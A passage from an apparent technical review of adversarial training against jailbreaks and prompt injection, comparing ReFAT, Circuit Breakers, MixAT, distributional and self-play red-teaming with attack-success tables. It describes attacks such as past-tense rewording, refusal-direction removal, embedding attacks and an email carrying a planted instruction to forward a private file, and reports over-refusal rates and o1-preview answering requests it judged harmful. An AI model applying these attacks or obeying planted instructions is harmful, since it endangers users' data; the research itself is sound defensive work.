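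Training made the model only modestly less useful. Its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points, far less than in the collapse that Dékány and colleagues measured in their Zephyr model. The team could still break the trained model by hand, for example by presenting a harmful request as a question about history.

On Llama-2-7B, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes, counted as in the CAT study, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The GPU-hours figure is a better guide to what developers would save.

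### A common path for different attacks

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue that very different text attacks change the same feature inside the model, which could explain why training on vectors protects against them.

To find this feature, they recorded the activations at the last token of the user's message for 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. At each layer, the average for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones gives a direction r. Removing the direction from an activation h means computing

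$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, if r̂ = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). The part of the activation that separates harmful from harmless requests is gone, and the rest is unchanged.

Yu and colleagues then examined successful attacks by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human writers on three models. On average, all four kinds of attack moved the activations of harmful requests roughly opposite to r, so that the requests looked more harmless. When the researchers restored the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. This suggests that the attacks depend on weakening the feature, though restoring it might make a model refuse regardless of how an attack works.

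They built a training method, ReFAT, on this finding. In place of a search, ReFAT removes r from the activations of a harmful request with some probability q, and trains the model to refuse either way:

$$-\,q\,\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x,\ r\text{ removed})\;-\;(1-q)\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The last term again covers ordinary requests. With r removed, the model has to recognise harm from other signs. ReFAT recomputes r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the model's activations change during training. This adds about 50% more forward passes to refusal training but no backward passes. CAT and latent adversarial training need 11 times as many of both as refusal training does.

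The next table gives success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automatic judges. In the "r removed" attack, the attacker replaces the activations' component along r with its average value for harmless requests.

| Training | GCG, Llama-3-8B | PAIR, Llama-3-8B | r removed, Llama-3-8B | GCG, Mistral-7B | PAIR, Mistral-7B | r removed, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
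| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| Latent | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | – | – | – |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

ReFAT's low rates in the "r removed" columns are unsurprising, because ReFAT trains against nearly the same attack. Its results against PAIR are more informative, and were the best on both models and on Gemma-7B, where PAIR's success rate fell from 38.4% to 8.8%. CAT and latent adversarial training did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama-3-8B.

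CAT's results on Mistral-7B show that training can protect a model more against text attacks than against edits to its activations. GCG's success rate fell by more than two thirds, but removing r still worked on 67.2% of requests. A text attack may need to weaken the feature, but a prompt may not be able to weaken it as thoroughly as editing the activations does.

Refusal training did nothing against GCG on Llama-3-8B in Yu and colleagues' experiment, although it had helped greatly in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment. This is probably partly because the earlier version also trained the model away from harmful answers, while Yu and colleagues' version only rewarded refusals. Differences in requests and judges also affect the results. When Yu and colleagues tested the latent adversarial model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, PAIR succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 3.3%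 in the original report. PAIR's success rate against the undefended model was also more than three times as high as in that report, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

ReFAT did little damage to usefulness. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points on the three models. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Mistral-7B answered 88.4% after training, down from 92.4%, and the other two models' rates hardly changed. ReFAT's training data included other examples from that test, which may have helped keep these rates high.

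Some of the GCG prompts that still worked made the model answer in another language or in slang. The harmless requests used to compute r were mostly in standard English, and Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied ones.

### Circuit Breakers

A model trained to refuse can usually still produce the harmful answer if something gets it past the refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, Circuit Breakers, that aims to make the harmful answer itself hard to produce. The method doesn't run attacks on the model during training, so it is an alternative to adversarial training.

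The training data has two parts. One contains harmful answers, many of them without the requests that led to them, because a well-trained model would otherwise go into its refusing state and never reach the activations that need to change. The other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. For a harmful text x_s and an ordinary text x_r, the losses are

$$L_s = \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) \qquad\qquad L_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

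where h_orig is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model and h_new the one in the model under training. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering L_s therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from the ones that used to produce it, while L_r keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on L_s and ends with equal weight on both.

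Zou and colleagues tested two models on *HarmBench*, with an R2D2 model for comparison. The embedding attack in the last row optimises the input vectors directly.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, Circuit Breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
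| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

R2D2 was slightly better against GCG, the attack used in its training, but Circuit Breakers did much better against the other attacks. Conversation scores fell by less than 0.1 points out of 10. But in a sample of real users' conversations, wrongful refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B.

Because the method works on harmful answers, developers do not need to anticipate every prompt that might lead to one. They still need examples of the relevant kinds of harmful answers. When the researchers trained on a single category of harm, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to that one.

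Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and raised its success rate from the low levels reported earlier to 100%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their own models, trained with CAT and CAPO, also fail against such attacks when the perturbation has no size limit.

These failures do not show that text attacks would succeed, because there may be no typed prompt that produces the same vectors. A company can block access to the embeddings by accepting only text. But anyone who downloads an open model can feed it any vectors, so embedding attacks are as real a threat to open models as jailbreaks.

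Models that accept images are an intermediate case, because a user can change pixel values almost continuously without access to the model's internals. Zou and colleagues attacked such a model with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by up to 32 on a 0–255 scale, and Circuit Breakers cut the share of harmful requests the model complied with by 84%. The attack is also a gradient search, so this result may depend as heavily on the attack's details as the one Schwinn overturned.

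## Widening the range of prompts used in training

Perturbing vectors lets training search around each harmful request with little compute, but the requests still come from a small, fixed set, and most have similar wording. A model trained this way can withstand strings that took hours to optimise but still answer a harmful request when someone changes its tense. Several newer methods therefore vary the prompts as well as the perturbations.

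### Refusals that depend on tense

The past-tense experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now old. One was R2D2, which its developers had trained against strings optimised by GCG. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it gave harmful answers to 23% of direct requests, and to 98% when each request was reworded in the past tense up to twenty times, with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama-3 as the judge, the figures were 21% and 56%. By either count, training on optimised strings had left the model open to harmful questions in plain English.

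The same gap appeared between two generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o was much better protected than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo against GCG, a known attack, but worse protected against the simpler method of rewording requests in the past tense. According to the Llama-3 judge, GCG strings optimised on another model worked on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against GPT-4o, while past-tense rewordings worked on 47% and 65% respectively.

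Unfamiliar wording is only part of the explanation, because the future tense worked less well. By the GPT-4 judge's count, the future tense succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the past tense succeeded on 88% and 53%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as harmless. Results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, give some support to the second idea. According to summaries of its reasoning, the model recognised that a past-tense request might be harmful but often answered anyway because the question was historical. Past-tense rewordings succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview, although many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. The filter in front of OpenAI's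 o1 models blocked 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

The evidence on translation is less clear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies in which preference training in English, including training to refuse, carried over to other languages. They suspect that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent past and present differently. Hu and colleagues cite work for the opposite view, but it concerns GPT-4 and languages with little training text. Refusals therefore probably carry over well to widely used languages and less well to rare ones.

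Developers can fix a known gap by training on examples of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the model on 50 other harmful requests and also measured over-refusal, the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that it refused.

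| Refusals as share of training data | Past-tense success, 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every version's training data included the same 394 rewordings. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,000 when rewordings made up 2% of the data to about 900 when they made up 30%, so a shortage of ordinary examples caused most of the extra refusals. The fix worked on new requests, but the researchers tested it only on the past tense, and developers cannot list every rewording in advance. *PAST2HARM* (2026) still attributes this weakness to refusal data written mostly in the present tense.

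### Rewording combined with perturbation

*MixAT* (mixed adversarial training) rewords each harmful request before perturbing it. The rewordings come from PAP, an attack in which a language model rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. CAT searches a small region around the embeddings of the original request. MixAT searches the same kind of region around each rewording:

$$S_{\text{CAT}} = \{x+\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{MixAT}} = \{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\}$$

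Here R(x) is the set of rewordings of the request x. By default, each training batch is equally likely to use rewordings or plain requests. The perturbation search and the fixed refusal are the same as in CAT.

Dékány and colleagues compared this with training on unperturbed rewordings alone, and with a version called DualAT that switches between unperturbed rewordings and perturbed plain requests. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests for Zephyr-7B. The combined rate also includes plain requests and the TAP and AutoDAN attacks. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal over-refusal.

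| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Written by people | At least one attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT, retrained | 25% | 55% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |

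Training on reworded prompts alone protected the model well against PAIR, which was not used in training, and hardly made it refuse harmless requests. The model remained vulnerable to GCG and to jailbreaks written by people. CAT had roughly the opposite strengths, and training on both kinds of input combined the strengths of the two methods.

MixAT's advantage over DualAT in the table is only three requests out of 40, but when Dékány and colleagues varied the share of rewordings from 10% to 90%, MixAT had the lower combined rate at eight of the nine settings. The combined rate fell from 75% with no rewordings to 22.5% with 10%, and larger shares brought no steady improvement.

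A larger test of 240 requests, which left out GCG and the human-written jailbreaks, gives more confidence in the overall result. At least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests against MixAT and on 56.2% against CAT. The effect on harmless requests is much less certain, because three models trained with the same settings but different random seeds answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of those in XSTest.

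MixAT also worked on most of the other models, though not equally well. The combined rate was 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, 25% on Llama3-8B and 52.5% on Mistral-7B. On Llama3-8B, GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time against MixAT and 7.5% against CAT. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT and never against CAT. MixAT also reduced the share of XSTest requests that Llama3-8B answered from 98% to 40%, compared with 48.4% under CAT.

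Dékány and colleagues reduced the weakness to GCG by using GCG strings in 10% of the training prompts. On Llama3-8B this lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5% and the combined rate to 15%, but training took almost eight times as long.

### Fixed and recomputed attacks

Dékány and colleagues also trained a version of MixAT on a fixed set of attacks, all computed against the original model. With this version, the combined success rate of the test attacks rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B. The Zephyr difference is only four requests and could be due to chance. The Llama difference is twelve requests and appears across very different attacks: the success rate rose from 2.5% to 30% for PAIR, from 22.5% to 40% for GCG, and from zero to 12.5% even for plain requests.

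Like the experiments on image classifiers, this supports using in-loop attacks. PAP's rewordings come from another model, so probably only the embedding perturbations went out of date as training changed the model. Part of the difference may also reflect a general change in how readily the model refuses, since the version with fixed attacks answered 56% of XSTest on Llama3-8B, compared with 40% for the ordinary version.

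### Sampling prompts that fit a harmful answer

PAP still relies on a human-written list of 40 strategies. Hu and colleagues' Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) instead uses inpainting to generate prompts that fit a known harmful answer.

They began with harmful behaviours from the *HarmBench* training set and had LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, write 1,000 prompts for each. They then ran these prompts on the model they wanted to train, had a judge model score the replies, and kept the 16 prompts per behaviour that drew the most harmful ones. This gave 1,600 prompts. Training perturbs their embeddings as in CAT and minimises

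$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_u}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x_u)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_u)\big)\Big]$$

D_harm is the set of harmful answers, and p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts x for a given answer y. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model p₀ and the model being trained, measured on ordinary conversations x_u. It grows as the trained model's replies in these conversations move away from the original's, and λ sets its weight. The perturbation δ has no size limit, so only the number of search steps limits the attack.

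The perturbations change during training, but the 1,600 prompts stay the same. Hu and colleagues' bound on the coverage error supports using such a sample only if the diffusion model imitates natural prompts accurately. They also give practical evidence for their choice of generator. Its prompts were less similar to one another than those from GCG or best-of-N, with an average cosine similarity of 0.178, and they worked on other models more often.

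### Results across attack families

Hu and colleagues tested seven versions of Llama3-8B on 100 requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. PAIR had 20 attempts per request, best-of-N made 1,000 variations, and inpainting used a set of 1,024 generated prompts. In the "repeated request" column, the attacker sends the plain request 1,000 times and succeeds if at least one reply is harmful.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | At least one attack | XSTest compliance |
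|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Sampled prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

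DAT's combined rate of 36% is less than half of the next best result, and nearly all of the difference comes from inpainting. Hu and colleagues used the same technique to make DAT's training prompts, so inpainting is a held-out attack for the other methods but not for DAT. The test requests came from a different collection, so the result shows that protection against inpainting carries over to new requests, but it can't show protection against a new attack. DAT may also have learned to recognise features peculiar to prompts from a diffusion model. Testing it on prompts from a different kind of generator could reveal this.

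The other four columns are a better test of transfer. Without inpainting, the combined rate lies between the highest of the four rates and their sum, so it is 13% to 17% for CAT, 8% to 18% for DAT, and 4% to 10% for MixAT. On this model, there is no clear evidence that DAT protects better than CAT against attacks not used in training, and MixAT may well do better than both.

DAT did better on Qwen2.5-14B:

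| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | At least one attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

Without inpainting, the same calculation gives 14% to 34% for CAT, 5% to 8% for DAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT. Here DAT clearly did better than CAT against held-out attacks, but no better than MixAT. Some of the improvement over CAT may come from a more thorough search during training, because on this model DAT used 40 steps to find each perturbation and CAT used 20.

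Training Llama3-8B on sampled prompts without perturbations roughly halved GCG's success rate compared with the undefended model, and reduced PAIR's to 13%, the same as with CAT. It hardly helped against best-of-N, which scrambles words and alters characters and capital letters. Adding perturbations removed this weakness but made the model slightly more vulnerable to inpainting. DAT's sampled prompts and perturbations therefore complement each other, as rewordings and perturbations did in MixAT.

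This comparison used the MixAT model that its developers released. Their own tests found a combined attack success rate of 15%, compared with 77% in Hu and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because the combined rate depends on which attacks are included, and without inpainting, Hu and colleagues' rate would have been at most 10%.

Hu and colleagues suspect that inpainting succeeds against MixAT because MixAT trains on attacks tuned to a single model, such as GCG's. That explanation fits the training data poorly, because only 10% of the prompts contained GCG strings, while 45% were PAP rewordings that another model had written in ordinary language. PAP's 40 persuasion strategies may instead cover too little of what people might write.

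Past-tense and translated requests were part of the motivation for DAT, but Hu and colleagues did not test it on either kind, and *MixAT*'s tests did not include them. Both methods might help with such requests, since they train on a wider range of natural wording than CAT does, but the evidence so far comes from other attacks.

### How many prompts, and which ones

Inpainting's success rate on Llama3-8B fell steadily as Hu and colleagues increased the number of sampled prompts per behaviour, reaching 22% with 16. The quality of the prompts mattered at least as much. The researchers trained one model on the best 16 of the 1,000 prompts written for each behaviour and another on the worst 16. When the two models complied equally often with harmless requests, inpainting succeeded on 22% of requests against the first and 61% against the second. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave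 a rate of 54%, which was still lower than with the 16 worst prompts.

Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts have to come from the part of natural language that is likely to draw harmful answers. However, they ranked the prompts by how well they worked on Llama3-8B, the model they were about to train. The best 16 may be better training material because they are natural, or just because the model still fails on them. Training on a prompt that the model already refuses does little, however natural the prompt is. Some of the worst prompts may also be badly written, since the generated text varied in quality. Comparing equally effective prompts that differ in how natural they are would separate these explanations.

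The 22% is also ten points lower than the 32% in the main comparison, although both models were trained on 16 prompts per behaviour. Part of the difference may come from the first model refusing more often, since compliance on XSTest was around 40% in the experiment on the number of prompts and 46.4% in the main results.

### The effect on harmless requests

On Llama3-8B, XSTest compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4% with DAT. It fell to the same level with CAT, so widening the range of prompts did not add to the loss caused by embedding perturbations. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT's compliance rate was eight points below CAT's but well above MixAT's. DAT hardly affected general knowledge. MMLU scores stayed at about 64% on Llama3-8B and fell from 78.9% to 77.3% on Qwen2.5-14B.

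Circuit Breakers is the only defence in the table whose XSTest score did not fall, but its training data included XSTest, so the score does not measure how it treats unfamiliar harmless requests. The table's scores are also not comparable with those in *MixAT*, where the undefended Llama3-8B answered 98% of XSTest.

Developers can choose a less strict setting. Hu and colleagues varied λ and the number of attack steps, and found that models trained with DAT resisted inpainting better than those trained with CAT or MixAT at every level of compliance. Even when a DAT model answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was as robust as models trained with the earlier methods. This is a modest achievement, because inpainting succeeded against those models at least 77% of the time on Llama3-8B. The models with low combined rates in the tables refuse many more harmless requests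 than before.

### Combining techniques from earlier attacks

A third approach uses published attacks to anticipate new ones. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks largely recombine techniques from earlier ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract these techniques, which they call adversarial skills, from 32 attack papers published over two years. The pipeline then compressed the skills into a smaller dictionary, and language models wrote a readable description of each entry.

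Dictionary methods of this kind generally represent an item a as a weighted sum of a few entries d_k:

$$a \approx \sum_k c_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{with most } c_k = 0$$

For example, a jailbreak that puts a past-tense question inside a fictional story might have two weights above zero, one for the change of tense and one for the story. If a new attack can be described with only a few old entries, it is new mainly in how it combines them.

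Dabas and colleagues report that such combinations explained unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills. The improvement is weak evidence by itself, because adding entries to a dictionary can never make the best fit worse. The number of entries needed to explain an unseen attack matters more, as does whether the same dictionary would fit harmless prompts just as well. Broad descriptions can also make attacks look alike. For example, "pretending to be someone else" would cover many prompts that have little else in common.

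Even if the hypothesis is right, a model that has learned to resist each technique separately may not resist them together. Tramèr and Boneh found this with blended attacks on image classifiers. Dabas and colleagues address this with Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which trains on varied combinations of skills instead of isolated attacks. They report that it substantially improves robustness to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks spread over several messages, and keeps over-refusal low. They also found that covering more skills was important and more data alone was not enough. This agrees with *MixAT*'s finding that adding a few rewordings helped a lot and adding more helped little.

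The Go experiments are a reason for caution, because the defended version of KataGo kept losing to new variations on the ring attack. Language models may generalise better from such training than KataGo did, but ASCoT can train only on the skills in its dictionary, which must already have been published.

The past-tense jailbreak fits the hypothesis quite well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that Crescendo, an earlier attack that leads up to a harmful request over several messages, sometimes ended with a question in the past tense. They found that this question often worked on its own. A dictionary built from Crescendo would have helped developers prepare for the simpler attack only if it had listed the change of tense as a separate skill.

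## Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers can train a second language model to write new attacks instead of relying on published ones. This attacker can change its strategy when an old one stops working. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go used the same approach. With language models, developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

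### Why a fixed attacker stops being useful

A defender learns from an attack only as long as the attack sometimes works. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use a common form of reinforcement learning that makes this easy to see. The defender writes several replies to the same attack, and reply i, which earns reward r_i, gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

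Training makes replies with positive weights more likely and replies with negative weights less likely. If three of the defender's four replies to an attack are safe and earn +1, and the fourth is harmful and earns −1, each safe reply gets a weight of about 0.58 and the harmful one gets −1.73. If all four are safe, every reward equals the mean, so the defender learns nothing from the attack. As the defender improves, a fixed attacker produces more attacks that draw only safe replies. Wallace and colleagues add that models quickly overfit to patterns in a limited set of attacks and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

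An attacker that always fails also has nothing to learn from, because none of its attempts scores better than the others. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore trains the attacker on a curriculum before training the two models together, so that the defender does not dominate from the start. Wen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests at all, so they first fine-tuned their attackers on examples of 20 rewriting strategies.

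### The two rewards

If a defender earned its reward only for avoiding harmful answers, its best strategy would be to refuse everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prevent this in a method called Self-RedTeam, which they first released in 2025. Leaving out some smaller terms, the rewards are

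$$R_{\text{defender}} = \underbrace{\pm\, r_{\text{harm}}}_{+\text{ if the reply is harmless}}\;\underbrace{\pm\, r_{\text{refusal}}}_{+\text{ if refusing or answering was right}} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{attacker}} = -R_{\text{defender}}$$

where r_harm and r_refusal are fixed positive amounts. Refusing a harmful request earns the defender both amounts, and so does answering a harmless one. Refusing a harmless request earns the first amount but loses the second. The attacker can therefore also score by writing a harmless request that looks suspicious enough for the defender to refuse it. Half of the requests in the training data are harmless. The attacker earns a further reward if its rewording of a harmful request is still harmful and its rewording of a harmless one is still harmless.

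An agent also has to finish its work. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a planted instruction to forward a private file. An agent that stops working protects the file but doesn't write the summary. GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, therefore learns alongside defenders that earn rewards for resisting planted instructions and completing the user's task. The attacker earns its reward only if it achieves its goal, such as getting the file. The two rewards are usually not exact opposites in this setting, because an agent that neither forwards the file nor writes the summary fails the user without achieving the attacker's goal.

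Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the defender answered some prompt harmfully, for a reward of −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium could be no higher than −1. But it would get at least zero by refusing everything, so it could gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium.

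As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. It also depends on how the judge model scores harm. Wen and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only on average. A model samples its replies, so it might answer one prompt harmfully 30% of the time, scoring −1, and usefully 70% of the time, scoring +1. Its average score of 0.4 is above zero, which satisfies the guarantee. Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They say computing it exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so their training only approximates it.

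### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a single model writes the attacks and answers them. Its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other, so the defender receives the prompt but not the attacker's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 plain requests. The attacker rewrote half of these, and the defender received the rest unchanged.

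For comparison, they also trained an attacker against a frozen defender. This attacker settled on one successful approach and used it in 86.3% of its attacks, whatever request it started from. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were as varied as if the model had used 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 against the frozen defender. The frozen defender never learned to resist the successful approach, so training kept rewarding the attacker for repeating it.

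The table compares self-play with training only the defender on Qwen2.5-14B, with and without ordinary conversations added to the training. The disguised requests come from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look like them. The *HarmBench* column covers 1,500 attacks that other researchers computed against other models.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that worked | *HarmBench* attacks that worked | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Answers preferred to GPT-4o's |
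|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

With conversations included, self-play lowered both attack success rates by about a quarter compared with training only the defender, though the model refused slightly more often. Without conversations, the model was safer still, but its answers were much worse. The comparison may overstate the advantage of self-play. Liu and colleagues describe the training data for the defender-only method as static attacks, but according to their appendix, the prompts were plain requests that were reworded only in the runs with an attacker. If so, part of the advantage comes simply from training on reworded prompts,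 and a frozen attacker might have provided some of it.

Liu and colleagues also ran three attacks that search for prompts that work on the trained model itself. PAIR and AutoDAN each write a single prompt, while X-Teaming breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking questions over several messages.

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
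| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

None of the three attacks was used in training, so these results are evidence that the robustness transfers to new attacks. The evidence is strongest for PAIR, which works much like the training attacker. X-Teaming still succeeded on most of the 50 test requests, and against the largest model it succeeded on only five fewer than against the original version. Each model was compared only with its original version, so the results do not show how much self-play added beyond simpler safety training.

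Self-play preserved compliance with harmless requests far better than most of the methods that perturb embeddings or activations. On XSTest, compliance rose slightly for the three Qwen models and for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 92.4% to 94.9%. When Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on the same Llama model, compliance fell to 0.4%. The settings probably explain part of that drop, because Hu and colleagues measured 44.4% for a latent adversarial version of the earlier Llama3-8B. The private reasoning also seems to matter for Llama. Without it, the model trained with self-play answered only 52.8% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

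Sharing one model between the roles saves memory, but Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing goals produce conflicting updates to the same parameters. Liu and colleagues found it important to normalise each role's rewards separately, which may reduce this conflict. *MAGIC* uses two models instead. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does too, and also lets the two sides have rewards that are not exact opposites. With separate models, a company can also release the defender and keep the attacker private.

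### One iteration of GPT-Red's training

OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026 and used in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, though the training also included jailbreaks.

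An iteration goes as follows:

1. The training system draws an environment, made up of a conversation, some files and one defender model.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a password or deleting a folder.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied, and the system discards the trial runs.
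4. Programs and judge models check that the attack respects the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack at the chosen point, and the defender resumes its work from there.
6. The system checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task, and gives each side its reward.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

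The third step makes GPT-Red much more like a human attacker than a program that sends a list of prompts. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that successive revisions succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and that the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

The validity check in the fourth step stops GPT-Red from winning with attacks that a real attacker could not carry out. For example, an outsider may control the text of a web page but not the search tool that fetches it. For jailbreaks, the system also rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation or similar change, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

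To get enough environments, Wallace and colleagues converted the tasks OpenAI already uses to train its models' ordinary skills. These tasks include browsing, reading email and calendars, calling functions, writing code and operating a computer from screenshots. The defender therefore practises resisting attacks while doing the kinds of work it will do for users.

### Three kinds of attacker

Wallace and colleagues made the comparison missing from Self-RedTeam in a smaller experiment. They trained a small GPT-5-series model separately against three attackers: one that was frozen, one that was frozen but could test its drafts on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. In held-out tests of direct prompt injection, the defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

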